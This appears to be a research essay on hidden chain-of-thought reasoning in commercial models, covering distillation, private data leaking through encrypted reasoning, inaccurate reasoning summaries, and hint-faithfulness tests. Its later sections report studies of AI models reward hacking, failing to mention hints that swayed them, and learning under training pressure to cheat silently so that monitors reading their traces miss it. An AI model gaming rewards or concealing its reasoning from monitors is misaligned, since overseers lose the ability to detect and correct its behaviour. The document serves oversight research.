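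The same experiments suggest that hiding traces does make copying harder. The Qwen model scored 71.2 per cent before any training, and the reconstructed traces raised that by less than 5 points. Training on the answers alone lowered the score, and training on the answers and summaries cut it to 19.8 per cent. Training on the traces that R1 displays openly gave 72.2 per cent, and on JEEBench, a harder set of science and mathematics questions, R1's traces did exactly as well as the reconstructed ones. At least for this small student model, OpenAI's hidden reasoning was little more useful than the reasoning DeepSeek publishes. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to help more when the hidden model is far ahead of the open ones, which is also when its developer has most to protect.

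Google's threat team notes that distillation doesn't usually put average users at risk, because the damage falls on developers and service providers. Anthropic argues that the public is also at risk, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. That argument supports hiding traces only to the extent that hiding them prevents copying, and Anthropic doesn't say how much it prevents. Several of the other defences Anthropic describes, including stricter identity checks and software that detects coordinated accounts, don't require hiding anything from honest customers.

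### Private data and confidential instructions

OpenAI tells companies that build chat services on gpt-oss not to show users the raw trace, partly because it may reveal their instructions to the model. For example, the bank might tell its model to be more generous about overtime when an applicant already has a mortgage there. If the model quoted that rule in its trace, an applicant who read the trace would learn part of the bank's lending policy.

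That is a good reason to keep the trace from the applicant, but not from the bank, which wrote the rule. With gpt-oss, the company that runs the model has the full text and can pass on a filtered summary. With OpenAI's hosted models, neither the bank nor the applicant sees the trace.

Hiding a reasoning trace doesn't remove any personal data it contains. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) analysed 6,708 sessions with Claude, GPT and Gemini models that people had posted on public sites for sharing code and data. The researchers recovered the text of 315,320 hidden reasoning blocks and used an AI model to look for private information in them.

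Only 0.3 per cent of the blocks contained any sensitive items, but a session had 47 blocks on average, and 4.9 per cent of sessions leaked at least one real sensitive item. Some of the logs came from benchmark tests with invented people, but those from genuine users yielded 62 keys that give software access to an online account, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses, among other things.

Of the 704 items from genuine users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible chat. The model may have taken them from its stored memory of the user, or the user may have deleted them from the chat before sharing the log. The other 640 also appeared in the visible chat, where a careful user could have found them, so hidden reasoning wasn't the only source of those leaks.

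Attempts to tidy up a session were a recurring cause of passwords ending up in published logs. When a user asks an agent to remove passwords from a project, the agent may list them in its hidden reasoning to work out what to delete. The user then checks the visible text, sees no passwords and publishes the log, which still contains them in an encrypted block.

Users can't remove a single password from a reasoning block they can't read. The only safe course is to delete the whole block, and the model then can't resume from that reasoning. A block from someone else's session may also contain instructions that neither the new user nor a monitor reading the visible text would notice.

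The researchers' approach stopped working after the providers acknowledged the report. However, any model that continues a conversation has to process its earlier reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues therefore consider encrypted reasoning only partly hidden, however good the encryption is, and advise users never to rely on it to protect secrets.

### Harmful detail in the trace

A model may have to consider dangerous information to give a safe answer, for example when working out why a question about chemicals is suspicious. When Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, it warned that the text might in rare cases include harmful material about child safety, cyberattacks or weapons. Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Claude Opus 4.8, whose hidden reasoning discussed a harmful subject at length while the visible answer contained only harmless material. They count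 this as evidence for hiding reasoning traces.

It is better evidence for filtering than for hiding everything, because the danger comes from particular passages that Anthropic expected to be rare. OpenAI's advice on gpt-oss also relies on a filter, a summarising model that blocks harmful content. But a summary removes a lot of harmless text too.

One risk that Anthropic raised in 2025 is that people might study a model's visible reasoning to find better ways around its safeguards. A filter for dangerous facts would miss this risk, because the useful passages would be those in which the model weighs whether to refuse, and they needn't contain anything dangerous in themselves. A filter could remove those passages too, but they are among those that a user whose request was wrongly refused would most want to read. Anthropic expected the security problems to become more serious as models became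 more capable, which would also make a filter's mistakes more harmful.

### User experience

OpenAI gave user experience as a factor in 2024 without explaining what it meant. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace to have Claude's usual personality, so users might find the text cold. It also said some of the ideas in the trace would be wrong or half-formed. It expected many users to find the trace helpful and others to find it frustrating.

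Answers also start to appear sooner when a customer chooses to receive no summary, because Anthropic's server skips sending the reasoning.

These are reasons to leave the trace out by default, but providers could still let customers switch it on, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic and Google both acknowledge in their guides that developers benefit from seeing how a model reasons. Google recommends studying the summaries to understand failures and improve prompts. Anthropic notes that the first few lines of some Claude 4 models' summaries were more detailed, which was particularly helpful for this kind of work. The later Claude Mythos Preview condenses its reasoning from the first word.

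### Choices between full display and none

The narrowest restriction is to remove individual passages and tell the reader. In 2025, Claude users who reached an encrypted passage saw the message "the rest of the thought process is not available for this response". This hides harmful detail while taking little away from other readers, but it barely hinders distillation, because a competitor could still train on everything else.

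Under tiered access, providers show more of the reasoning to customers who have identified themselves or signed a contract. This counters distillation more directly than summarising does, because the campaigns that Anthropic described depended on fraudulent accounts. But access may depend on a customer's commercial importance. A bank with a large contract might obtain the reasoning behind its loan decisions, while a small charity that helps rejected applicants probably would not.

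Vetted researchers are a natural group to admit, and they need far less text than a competitor would. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often summaries leave out an important influence, and the true rate is about 30 per cent. To estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.05^2} \approx 323$$

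randomly chosen pairs of summary and trace. The campaign against Gemini involved more than 100,000 prompts. A provider could therefore limit each researcher to a few thousand traces, which would be enough for several such audits but of little use for copying a model. Vetting would have to be strict, because security research programmes were among the routes that, according to Anthropic, people had most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.

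Storing traces on the provider's servers prevents leaks through customers' logs, because customers hold only a reference number and can't accidentally publish passwords hidden in the traces. Panfilov and colleagues recommend this as a strong defence, although the provider has to store more data and run more complicated systems. It also leaves private data in the provider's hands, which some customers' agreements rule out, and it doesn't let users read any more of the reasoning. A provider could instead delete the reasoning after every turn, as some Qwen models can. This protects privacy better but destroys evidence that investigators might need if something goes wrong.

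Panfilov and colleagues also suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. They argue that, commercial concerns aside, many users reading full traces would provide better oversight than a small group of safety researchers. Older reasoning also becomes less valuable to competitors as open models catch up. The drawback is that overseers would learn mostly about older models, while newer ones, which matter more, may reason differently.

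In 2025, Anthropic suggested another compromise, in which a model would keep its reasoning private by default but answer truthfully when asked about it, though it might be allowed to refuse some requests. A loan officer could then ask whether the manager's note had made a difference. But the officer would have to trust the reply, which could be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described a method it hadn't used.

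## Displayed summaries compared with raw reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues looked for private data in hidden reasoning and also compared a small set of recovered traces with the summaries that Anthropic and OpenAI returned. This comparison is the most direct evidence so far of how accurately commercial models' summaries reflect their raw reasoning.

### Thirty-three traces and their summaries

The researchers found that, on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summaries. The summaries may have left out only repetition, so the researchers also compared the content.

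For this comparison, the researchers used the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam. They kept a recovered trace only if its length was within 5 per cent of the token count the provider reported for the hidden reasoning. This left 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, each for a different problem. AI tools flagged possible discrepancies, and the researchers then read every pair themselves.

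In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. The problems had been public for more than a year, so the model had probably seen the answers in training. Panfilov and colleagues report that in 8 of these 9 cases the summary also gave the answer before the derivation. Readers of those summaries could see that the model had started from an answer and worked towards it.

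The exception was a geometry problem about a rectangle inside a circle. The trace opens with the answer, 293, and continues "Let me verify by computing". The summary changes that phrase to "Let me set up coordinates", although the calculation that follows is the same. Panfilov and colleagues point out that a reader could take the calculation for the source of the answer, when the model was only checking an answer it already had. The summary they print no longer explains the purpose of the calculation, but it also opens with 293, so an attentive reader could still see that the answer came first.

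Another Opus summary stated a guess as fact. The problem asked for the area of a region in the form $a\sqrt{b}$, and then for $a + b$. In the trace, the model started with the answer 510, guessed with a question mark that the area was $225\sqrt{3}/2$, abandoned that guess and calculated $507\sqrt{3}$, which gives 507 + 3 = 510. The summary gave the abandoned figure as the area, without the question mark, and later gave the calculated area as well. According to Anthropic's documentation, summaries can stream as they arrive. If this summary was written before the trace was finished, the summariser had no access to the later text in which the model abandoned the guess. That may have contributed to the error, although the question mark was already in the trace.

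GPT-5.6 Sol's summary of its reasoning on a probability problem, which divided twelve letters into six pairs, was much worse. In the trace, the model counted 1,920 favourable arrangements out of 10,395, simplified the fraction to 128/693 and ended with a few notes on presenting the answer. The summary covered only those notes and contained no mathematics. It also seems to misstate them. The note "compare first; unique first" apparently means that no two of the words share a first letter, but the summary describes a plan to list words in alphabetical order, "focusing on unique words first".

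Panfilov and colleagues consider these errors consistent with a weaker model summarising the work of a stronger one. They don't give a total number of errors, so the 33 pairs don't yield an error rate. If the nine cases were a random sample, the result of eight out of nine is compatible with a true rate from about 52 to 99.7 per cent. All the problems were mathematical, and none contained a planted influence like the manager's note in the loan case.

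The researchers also had no original traces to check the recovered ones against. A matching length suggests that a recovered trace is complete, but not that every word is right. A 5 per cent tolerance allows a difference of 50 tokens in a 1,000-token trace, and "Let me verify by computing" is only about five. The findings about the missing phrase and the missing question mark are therefore the most vulnerable to recovery errors. The summary without mathematics is stronger evidence, even though GPT traces were harder to recover accurately, because a few wrong words could not explain a whole missing calculation.

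### Hard-to-read reasoning behind fluent summaries

OpenAI's summariser may also be working from text that is harder to summarise. Panfilov and colleagues found compressed, repetitive language in the reasoning of several GPT models and call it widespread, although they don't measure how common it is. GPT-5.5's reasoning about a set of web-page components includes "Need app.css truncated. Need maybe not need." and continues in that style for many paragraphs. A programmer could follow much of it, so it looks more like shorthand than coded language.

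The system card for o1, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, contains an early example of oddly worded reasoning: "There's no disclaim synergy with real references" (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI had the original text, so errors in recovering a trace can't explain the wording.

A summary in smooth English can hide how unclear the original reasoning was. If one model's reasoning is harder to read than its predecessor's, customers may see equally readable summaries of both and have no sign of the difference. The summariser also has to pick one meaning when the trace is ambiguous, as it apparently did with "unique first", and readers aren't told that other meanings were possible.

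Summaries may leave out informative details. In one test, the researchers asked a model to reason privately about an obscure chemistry topic and to reply only "Ready". In its reasoning, the model went through several reactions in clipped phrases and remarked that inaccuracies were irrelevant because the reasoning was private. A summary could truthfully report that the model had considered the mechanism and history of a chemical reaction, but without the remark about inaccuracies, a reader would probably trust the chemistry too much.

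### When only the answer remains

Readers who see only a model's answer can miss much of what its reasoning trace discloses about the use of hints. In hint tests on 12 models with open traces, Young searched the traces and the answers separately for keywords connected with each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". For GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0 per cent of the traces and 0.0 per cent of the answers contained a keyword. The averages across all 12 models were about 87.5 per cent for traces and 28.6 per cent for answers.

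In a follow-up, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 answers that had followed a hint to a wrong option:

| Keyword in the trace | Keyword in the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Of the 9,222 cases with a keyword in the trace, 63 per cent had none in the answer. The hint appeared only in the trace in 94.7 per cent of cases for Step-3.5-Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, but in 23.7 per cent for DeepSeek R1. The kind of hint also mattered. A professor's opinion was mentioned in both the trace and the answer in 58.8 per cent of cases, whereas a leaked answer key was mentioned only in the trace in 62.7 per cent. Someone reading only the answers would therefore often have missed the answer key's influence, which most people would want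 to know about.

Keyword matching probably exaggerates the gap. Young's lists include ordinary words such as "source", "sequence" and "evaluation", and a trace of several thousand tokens is more likely than a short answer to contain one by accident. The prompt also told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter has no room for an acknowledgement. Young's first paper describes the models as suppressing their acknowledgements, but some may just have been brief. In either case, a reader who sees only the answer misses the information.

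A summary could restore some of it, because the summariser works from the trace. Young's study didn't use a summariser, so its results can't show how much.

### Hint tests that score two models at once

Researchers who run hint tests on closed models now usually have to judge summaries, so their scores depend on the summariser as well as on the model that did the reasoning. Consider only answers that a hint changed. Let $m$ be the share whose traces mention the hint, $r$ the share of those mentions that the summary keeps, and $f$ the share of the other summaries that mention the hint even though the trace does not. The test then measures

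$$s = m\,r + (1 - m)\,f.$$

A score of 28 per cent could come from a model that mentions the hint in 28 per cent of its traces and a summariser that keeps every mention, or from a model that mentions it in 56 per cent and a summariser that drops half the mentions. If the summariser never adds a mention, the score is a minimum for the share of traces that mention the hint. It may not be a minimum if the summariser picks up the hint from the prompt and mentions it when the trace did not.

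Comparisons between models are especially uncertain. In the forum replication that covered thirty models, GPT-5 acknowledged hints fairly often, while the GPT-5.6 models rarely did, but the judge could read only summaries of their reasoning. The GPT-5.6 models may disclose less in their traces, but a change of summariser or a more compressed style of reasoning could also have lowered their scores. The gap the replication found between wrong and right hints is less affected by these problems, because it comes from comparing results within each model.

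Technical faults can distort the scores further. In the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a fault that made GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini return empty summaries when users requested concise ones. An automated test that treated an empty summary as reasoning that didn't mention the hint would have recorded every hint as concealed.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) proposes a reporting rule that would make such problems visible. Anyone making a claim about oversight would have to state which property they tested, what level of access they had to the reasoning and which text they examined. Researchers could not report a score based on summaries as the faithfulness of a trace without disclosing that they had used summaries.

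### What providers have measured

OpenAI's published figures on its summarisers concern safety, not accuracy. For the o1 system card, OpenAI used its standard set of requests for disallowed content to test an earlier version of the model. In 0.06 per cent of completions, the summary contained disallowed content but the answer did not. OpenAI also checked whether summaries improperly reproduced training data and found no cases.

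In the 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI scored the summariser at 0.95 for avoiding unsafe output, which implies that about one summary in twenty broke its content policy. The o1 figure left out cases in which the answer also contained disallowed content, whereas the later score appears to count every summary, so the difference between them doesn't show that summaries had become less safe.

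The summary that replaced a probability calculation with remarks about formatting would score perfectly on both measures. The measures can also conflict with accuracy. OpenAI trained the o1 summariser to leave out disallowed content, so a summary that omits a dangerous passage succeeds in a safety test even though it is a less complete account of the trace.

Only around 5 per cent of thought processes in Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were long enough to be summarised, according to Anthropic's 2025 system card for the models, as quoted in a comment in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. Users saw the rest in full. Anthropic now summarises all the reasoning it displays, so a summariser's mistakes can affect any of it. The company's documentation gives no error rate for these summaries.

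### How to test a summariser fairly

To test a summariser fairly, the tester needs to know what each summary should contain. One way is to plant facts in the traces. The tester could add a sentence about the manager's note to a loan trace, run the summariser on the altered trace and check whether the summary mentions the note. Inserting text causes less trouble here than in experiments on a model's own reasoning, because a summariser always reads another model's text. An awkward sentence might still stand out and reach the summary more often than a natural one, so some planted facts should come from prompts that lead the reasoning model to write about them itself.

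The planted facts should vary in position, since GPT-5.6 Sol's summary covered only the end of the trace. They should also vary in certainty. In one trace the model might conclude that the note settles the matter, in another that it might be relevant, and in a third it might consider the note and set it aside. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a similar method for summaries of documents. Its graders receive a document containing a known claim and decide whether the summary keeps both the claim's meaning and its "epistemic strength", or how firmly it is stated.

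Testers need to count omissions and inventions separately. To find omissions, they check whether each fact planted in the trace appears in the summary. To find inventions, they check each claim in the summary against the trace. *Averaging Bias* (2026) does this kind of check on document summaries by having a grader take one sentence of the summary at a time and accept it only if the source supports every factual claim in it. Traces without the planted fact serve as controls, because if a summary of one mentions the fact, the summariser invented it.

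Applied to the three faulty AIME summaries, the two counts give very different results:

| Problem | What the summary left out | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a region | The doubt about a guessed value | An area that the model had abandoned |
| Rectangle in a circle | The sign that the calculation was a check | Nothing |
| Pairs of letters | All the mathematics | A plan to list "unique words first" |

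A single overall score would hide these differences. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) grades summaries of news articles from 0 to 5 on four separate scales: factual consistency, coverage of the main points, clarity and conciseness. The summary about formatting might score well on clarity and conciseness but would score close to zero on coverage. The error in the rectangle summary is harder to catch because nearly every sentence has a counterpart in the trace. To detect it, the tester would have to label each important step in advance as a guess, a derivation or a check, then see whether the summary presents the step the same way.

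The number of planted facts determines how strong a claim the results can support. If the summariser keeps all of them, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it omits fewer than 1 per cent only after about

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299$$

independent trials. People should label a sample of the pairs too, given how widely AI judges disagreed over what counts as acknowledging a hint.

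With both error rates known, researchers could correct hint tests on closed models. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

$$m = \frac{s - f}{r - f}.$$

If 28 per cent of summaries mention the hint, and the summariser keeps 70 per cent of genuine mentions and adds a false mention for 5 per cent of the traces that have none, then about 35 per cent of the traces mention the hint. This correction is reliable only if the summariser was tested on similar hints and similar traces, because it may keep a much smaller share of genuine mentions when the reasoning is compressed than when it is ordinary prose.

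A provider could let outside auditors run much of this test without revealing any hidden reasoning. The auditors would supply reasoning traces, for example from DeepSeek R1, and the provider would return summaries of them. The results might overstate how well the summariser normally performs, because the text it usually handles may be harder to summarise. Auditors would therefore also need some pairs of raw traces and summaries from the provider's own models.

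## What happens when training acts on the reasoning text

Training can change the raw reasoning trace itself, which is much harder to detect than a difference between the trace and its summary. An auditor could find a sentence that a filter removed from the display, because it remains on the provider's server, but not one that training has stopped the model from writing. Training also adjusts the parameters that produce both the trace and the answer, and it can change either without changing the other.

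### How a penalty removes the words and leaves the behaviour

In a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, the model makes $G$ attempts at the same problem, each consisting of a trace and an output. A grader gives attempt $i$ a reward $R_i$, and the attempt's advantage $A_i$ is the amount by which that reward exceeds the group's average. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use an update that, in its simplest form, moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

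$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{i,t} \mid q, z_{i,1}, \dots, z_{i,t-1}), \qquad A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j,$$

where $q$ is the problem and $z_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$. The update pushes up the probability of every token in an above-average attempt and pushes down the probability of every token in a below-average one. It doesn't identify which tokens earned the reward.

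Suppose a developer trains a model to repair faulty programs and rewards it with one point when the repaired program passes a set of tests. The model can cheat by writing special cases that return the expected answers without fixing the fault. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The developer notices the model planning such cheats in its traces, and starts deducting a point whenever a trace mentions one. With invented figures, eight attempts might go like this:

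| Attempts | Tests | Deduction | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cheat and mention it | Pass | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 cheats without mentioning it | Pass | 0 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 1 makes an honest repair that works | Pass | 0 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 make honest repairs that fail | Fail | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The update discourages the four open cheats, as the developer intended, but it also encourages the silent cheat exactly as much as the successful repair. Since honest attempts work only one time in three, their average advantage is about 0.08, compared with 0.75 for silent cheating. After many rounds, silent cheating would replace both open cheating and honest attempts. The developer would see rising test scores and traces with no mention of cheating, and could easily conclude that the penalty had worked.

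This result depends on the tests missing the cheat, since otherwise the silent version would lose its reward too. It also depends on the model being able to cheat without writing the plan down. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the penalty removes the model's propensity to write about cheating, but it can't remove a need to do so. Adding special cases for a handful of tests takes very little written reasoning, but a cheat with many dependent steps would still require it, perhaps in disguise.

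Baker and colleagues at OpenAI drew attention to the danger of training that acts on the reasoning text in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Davies and Bearman cite that paper in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) and describe the problem as pressure on models to hide bad intentions while the underlying behaviour stays the same. Yan and Hewitt list the Baker paper with four others in which training against a monitor could make traces less useful for monitoring.

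Google DeepMind has since measured a similar effect. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the company's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The report analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. During the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while hacking-related words in the text became 61 per cent rarer. The share of hacks the model carried out silently rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the thoughts is the likely cause.

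If the number of hacks rose by about the same 26 per cent, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while acknowledged ones fell by only about a tenth. The model still acknowledged most of its hacks at the end of the run, so a monitor would have remained useful, but it would have counted slightly fewer hacks while the behaviour was getting worse.

### Rewards that never read the trace

Grading only the output removes the direct penalty on the trace, but training can still change the trace in two ways. The same parameters generate both the trace and the output, so if a grader marks down answers that mention cheating, the model may learn to avoid the subject everywhere. The sum over $t$ in the update also covers the trace's tokens. A trace that mentions cheating makes an answer that mentions it more likely, so the update discourages such traces even though the grader never reads them. Yan and Hewitt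 cite work by Drori and colleagues (2025) on this kind of spillover, and a 2026 paper by Hadida and colleagues whose title reports that obfuscation learned this way can generalise to unseen tasks.

Yan and Hewitt's own experiments found a related problem with rewards that contain a mistake. They trained three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, on three tasks. For each task, one copy of the model received a reward that matched the instructions and another received a faulty one:

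| Task | Instruction | What the faulty reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Score two responses that people liked equally | Preferring Gemini's response to Claude's |
| Coding | Solve a programming problem | Passing at least one test and failing at least one |

A second model, the monitor, then read the instructions and the trace, but not the output, and judged whether the first model was pursuing the stated aim. Copies trained on the faulty reward hacked in 87 per cent of cases on average, compared with 5 per cent for the other copies. The monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the hacks. On the length task, some outputs were three times the permitted length, although their traces mostly discussed how to stay within the limit. In some of the coding runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

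A more capable monitor did only a little better, and no better on the judging task, where the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mainly reason about what the prompt asks while learning to produce what the reward favours. The failure also occurred without an open contradiction between the prompt and the reward. When Yan and Hewitt left the word limit out of the prompt, the traces became less informative for two of the three models.

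These figures are for a monitor that can't see the output. An overseer who could see it could count the words on the length task and run more tests on the coding task. The judging task is more worrying because a single biased score looks like any other, much as a reader in the loan case can't learn anything about the manager's note from the recommendation. The rewards were also more perverse than a developer's mistakes are likely to be, because the coding reward gave nothing for a fully correct program. A reward that is wrong only occasionally would exert less pressure, though it would also be harder to notice.

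### Traces graded by accident

Developers can also apply direct pressure by accident. OpenAI has a policy of not grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. In 2026 it built a system to detect breaches and scanned earlier training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the scan found that language models acting as graders had been able to read the chains of thought in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

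Anthropic has accidentally exposed chains of thought to the reward function several times. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training, and a miscommunication had exposed some of Opus 4's. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the earlier Opus 4.6 error.

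OpenAI's result is the best evidence so far that some pressure on traces does no harm, or too little to detect. The earlier example suggests why. If a grader saw the traces in only 8 per cent of attempts, a one-point deduction for admitting to cheating would average 0.08 points per attempt. The model would then gain only about a twelfth as much by leaving out the admission as it would if the grader always saw the traces. It would gain even less if the grader were scoring something else, such as helpfulness, and usually ignored admissions. Google's run shows that more direct pressure can cause harm. The two cases suggest that the danger grows with how often the grader sees the trace and how reliably it penalises admissions. Neither company was running an experiment to find how much pressure causes harm.

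The analysis after an accident must also rely partly on evidence that the accident may have made unreliable. A test with a planted hint can still work, because the researcher knows what influenced the answer. But if a developer searches ordinary traces for signs of bad intent and finds none, the model may have no bad intent or may have learned not to write about it. Damage could also outlast the affected model, since developers sometimes use one model's traces to start training the next.

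### Pressure from ordinary progress

Traces can become less informative even if no grader ever reads them. Pachocki and colleagues studied the whole course of a model's development and examined two properties relevant to monitorability. The first is how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down. The second is controllability, which is how well it can shape its trace when told to, for instance by leaving out a subject.

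The first property improves with initial training on large amounts of text. Developers track that training with perplexity, which is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

for a text of $N$ tokens. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity goes with more unwritten reasoning, and Pachocki and colleagues found that certain changes in architecture also increase it. The forum user draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

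This makes the problem hard to avoid by policy. A developer can keep graders away from the trace, but lowering perplexity is the purpose of initial training, and no company is likely to give it up. The correlation means that a model will be able to carry out more cheats, and more difficult ones, without writing out its reasoning, and a penalty or a faulty reward can then hide them. It does not by itself mean that the model will stop writing useful traces.

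The evidence on how well models can control their reasoning traces is less consistent. An earlier study by OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at it. Larger models were somewhat better, but control fell quickly with more training after the initial stage and with longer reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues report that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase this control. Both findings can be true if the effect depends on what the later training rewards. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found substantially more control in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessors, and that Anthropic found slightly more in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview.

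After adjusting for trace length, Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon as no better at controlling its trace than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is only limited reassurance, because according to Cheng, writing in autumn 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any other model at the time. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, because the benchmark didn't yet exist.

Davies and Bearman treat a model's ability to control its trace as a likely precondition for deliberate concealment, though a model with that ability may never use it to deceive anyone. A model that has learned from a penalty to hack without saying so in its trace doesn't need deliberate control, because training has already changed what it tends to write.

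### Training for candour

If training can make traces less candid, it might also make them more candid. In Anthropic's hint study of April 2025, Chen and colleagues trained Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct results. They expected that a model with more practice at using its reasoning would also disclose more of what influenced it. The faithfulness score rose at first, by 63 per cent in relative terms on MMLU and 41 per cent on GPQA, then levelled off at 28 per cent on MMLU and 20 per cent on GPQA. This training rewards a trace for leading to a right answer, which it can do without mentioning a hint.

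The training method with which Jia and colleagues kept answers dependent on the trace leaves the reward alone and changes how the update uses it. In this method, called CoT Gradient, each linear layer of the network computes

$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + \bigl(X \odot (1 - m)\bigr)\,\mathrm{sg}(W) + b.$$

Here $X$ holds the vectors for all the tokens, $W$ and $b$ are the layer's parameters, and $m$ is 1 for tokens in the trace and 0 for the rest. The training software treats the copy of $W$ marked $\mathrm{sg}$ as a constant. The layer's output doesn't change, but only its work on the trace can directly change $W$. The model can still see the prompt when it answers, but training stops strengthening the direct route from the prompt to the answer and instead strengthens the route through the trace.

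Researchers tested CoT Gradient on code repair, using small Gemma models that could see some of the tests. Under every training method, the 4-billion-parameter model soon passed almost all the visible tests, often by using a look-up table of the expected answers, but only about 32 per cent of the hidden ones. After standard training, its traces almost never revealed the table. One trace listed generic concerns, such as empty input, before the model gave an answer made up of hard-coded cases. With CoT Gradient, nearly all the cheating traces contained the table. A narrower method, which only prevented training from strengthening the answer's direct attention to the prompt, had made traces more open in arithmetic but did not do so in code repair.

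The most encouraging result came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics without any hints. Jia and colleagues then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. Standard training and CoT Gradient produced models that were about equally accurate without hints and followed the wrong hints about equally often. Among answers that followed a hint, fewer and fewer reasoning traces disclosed it as standard training went on, whereas with CoT Gradient about 90 per cent did so at least implicitly. The model can't have learned to mention hints as a special case, because it saw none in training.

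Anwar and colleagues instead add a training stage that rewards traces for carrying information about the model's output. The reward requires neither examples of bad behaviour nor a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. They tested it on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor: one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three, which suggests that at least some of the damage is reversible.

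A trace can satisfy this reward just by stating the answer in advance, as it can with the formal test of sufficiency. That may be enough for monitoring code, since Yan and Hewitt's monitor caught more hacks when the trace included a draft of the program, where the flaw was visible. In the loan case, a trace that only stated the answer would not mention the manager's note.

Yan and Hewitt target the motive more directly. After an ordinary training run, they show a language model several attempts with different rewards and ask for eight guesses at what the reward favours. They keep the guess that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt. Then they train again from the start, adding that guess to half of the prompts but teaching the model to produce the resulting traces without it. The share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18 to 85 per cent, and some coding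 traces included the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution". The hack rate fell only from 87 to 79 per cent. On the judging task, the monitor also flagged properly trained models for stating a legitimate aim.

The description may be more useful than the second round of training. One description read: "A high reward is predicted by the response exceeding the 1,351-word limit." A developer who reads that can fix the reward and doesn't need a model that cheats openly. The second round of training is useful mainly when the fault is too diffuse to fix.

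These methods mostly made cheating visible without stopping it, and they were used on models with at most about 120 billion parameters. The methods' benefits are also easy to undo. Once traces are candid, a monitor will flag more of them, and a developer who uses those flags in the reward will recreate the incentive to hide cheating shown in the table of eight attempts.

### Whether hiding the trace keeps it candid

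The case against training on traces gives providers an argument for not showing them. Raw traces can contain rude, confused or alarming sentences. If customers could read them, some would complain and others would publish the worst examples. The provider would then want to make the text look acceptable, and training would be an effective way to do it. But training may remove the sentences without removing their causes, so the provider's own monitors would lose evidence. If the traces are hidden, the provider doesn't need to make them acceptable to customers. OpenAI used this kind of reasoning when it hid o1's chain of thought, although it also had commercial reasons.

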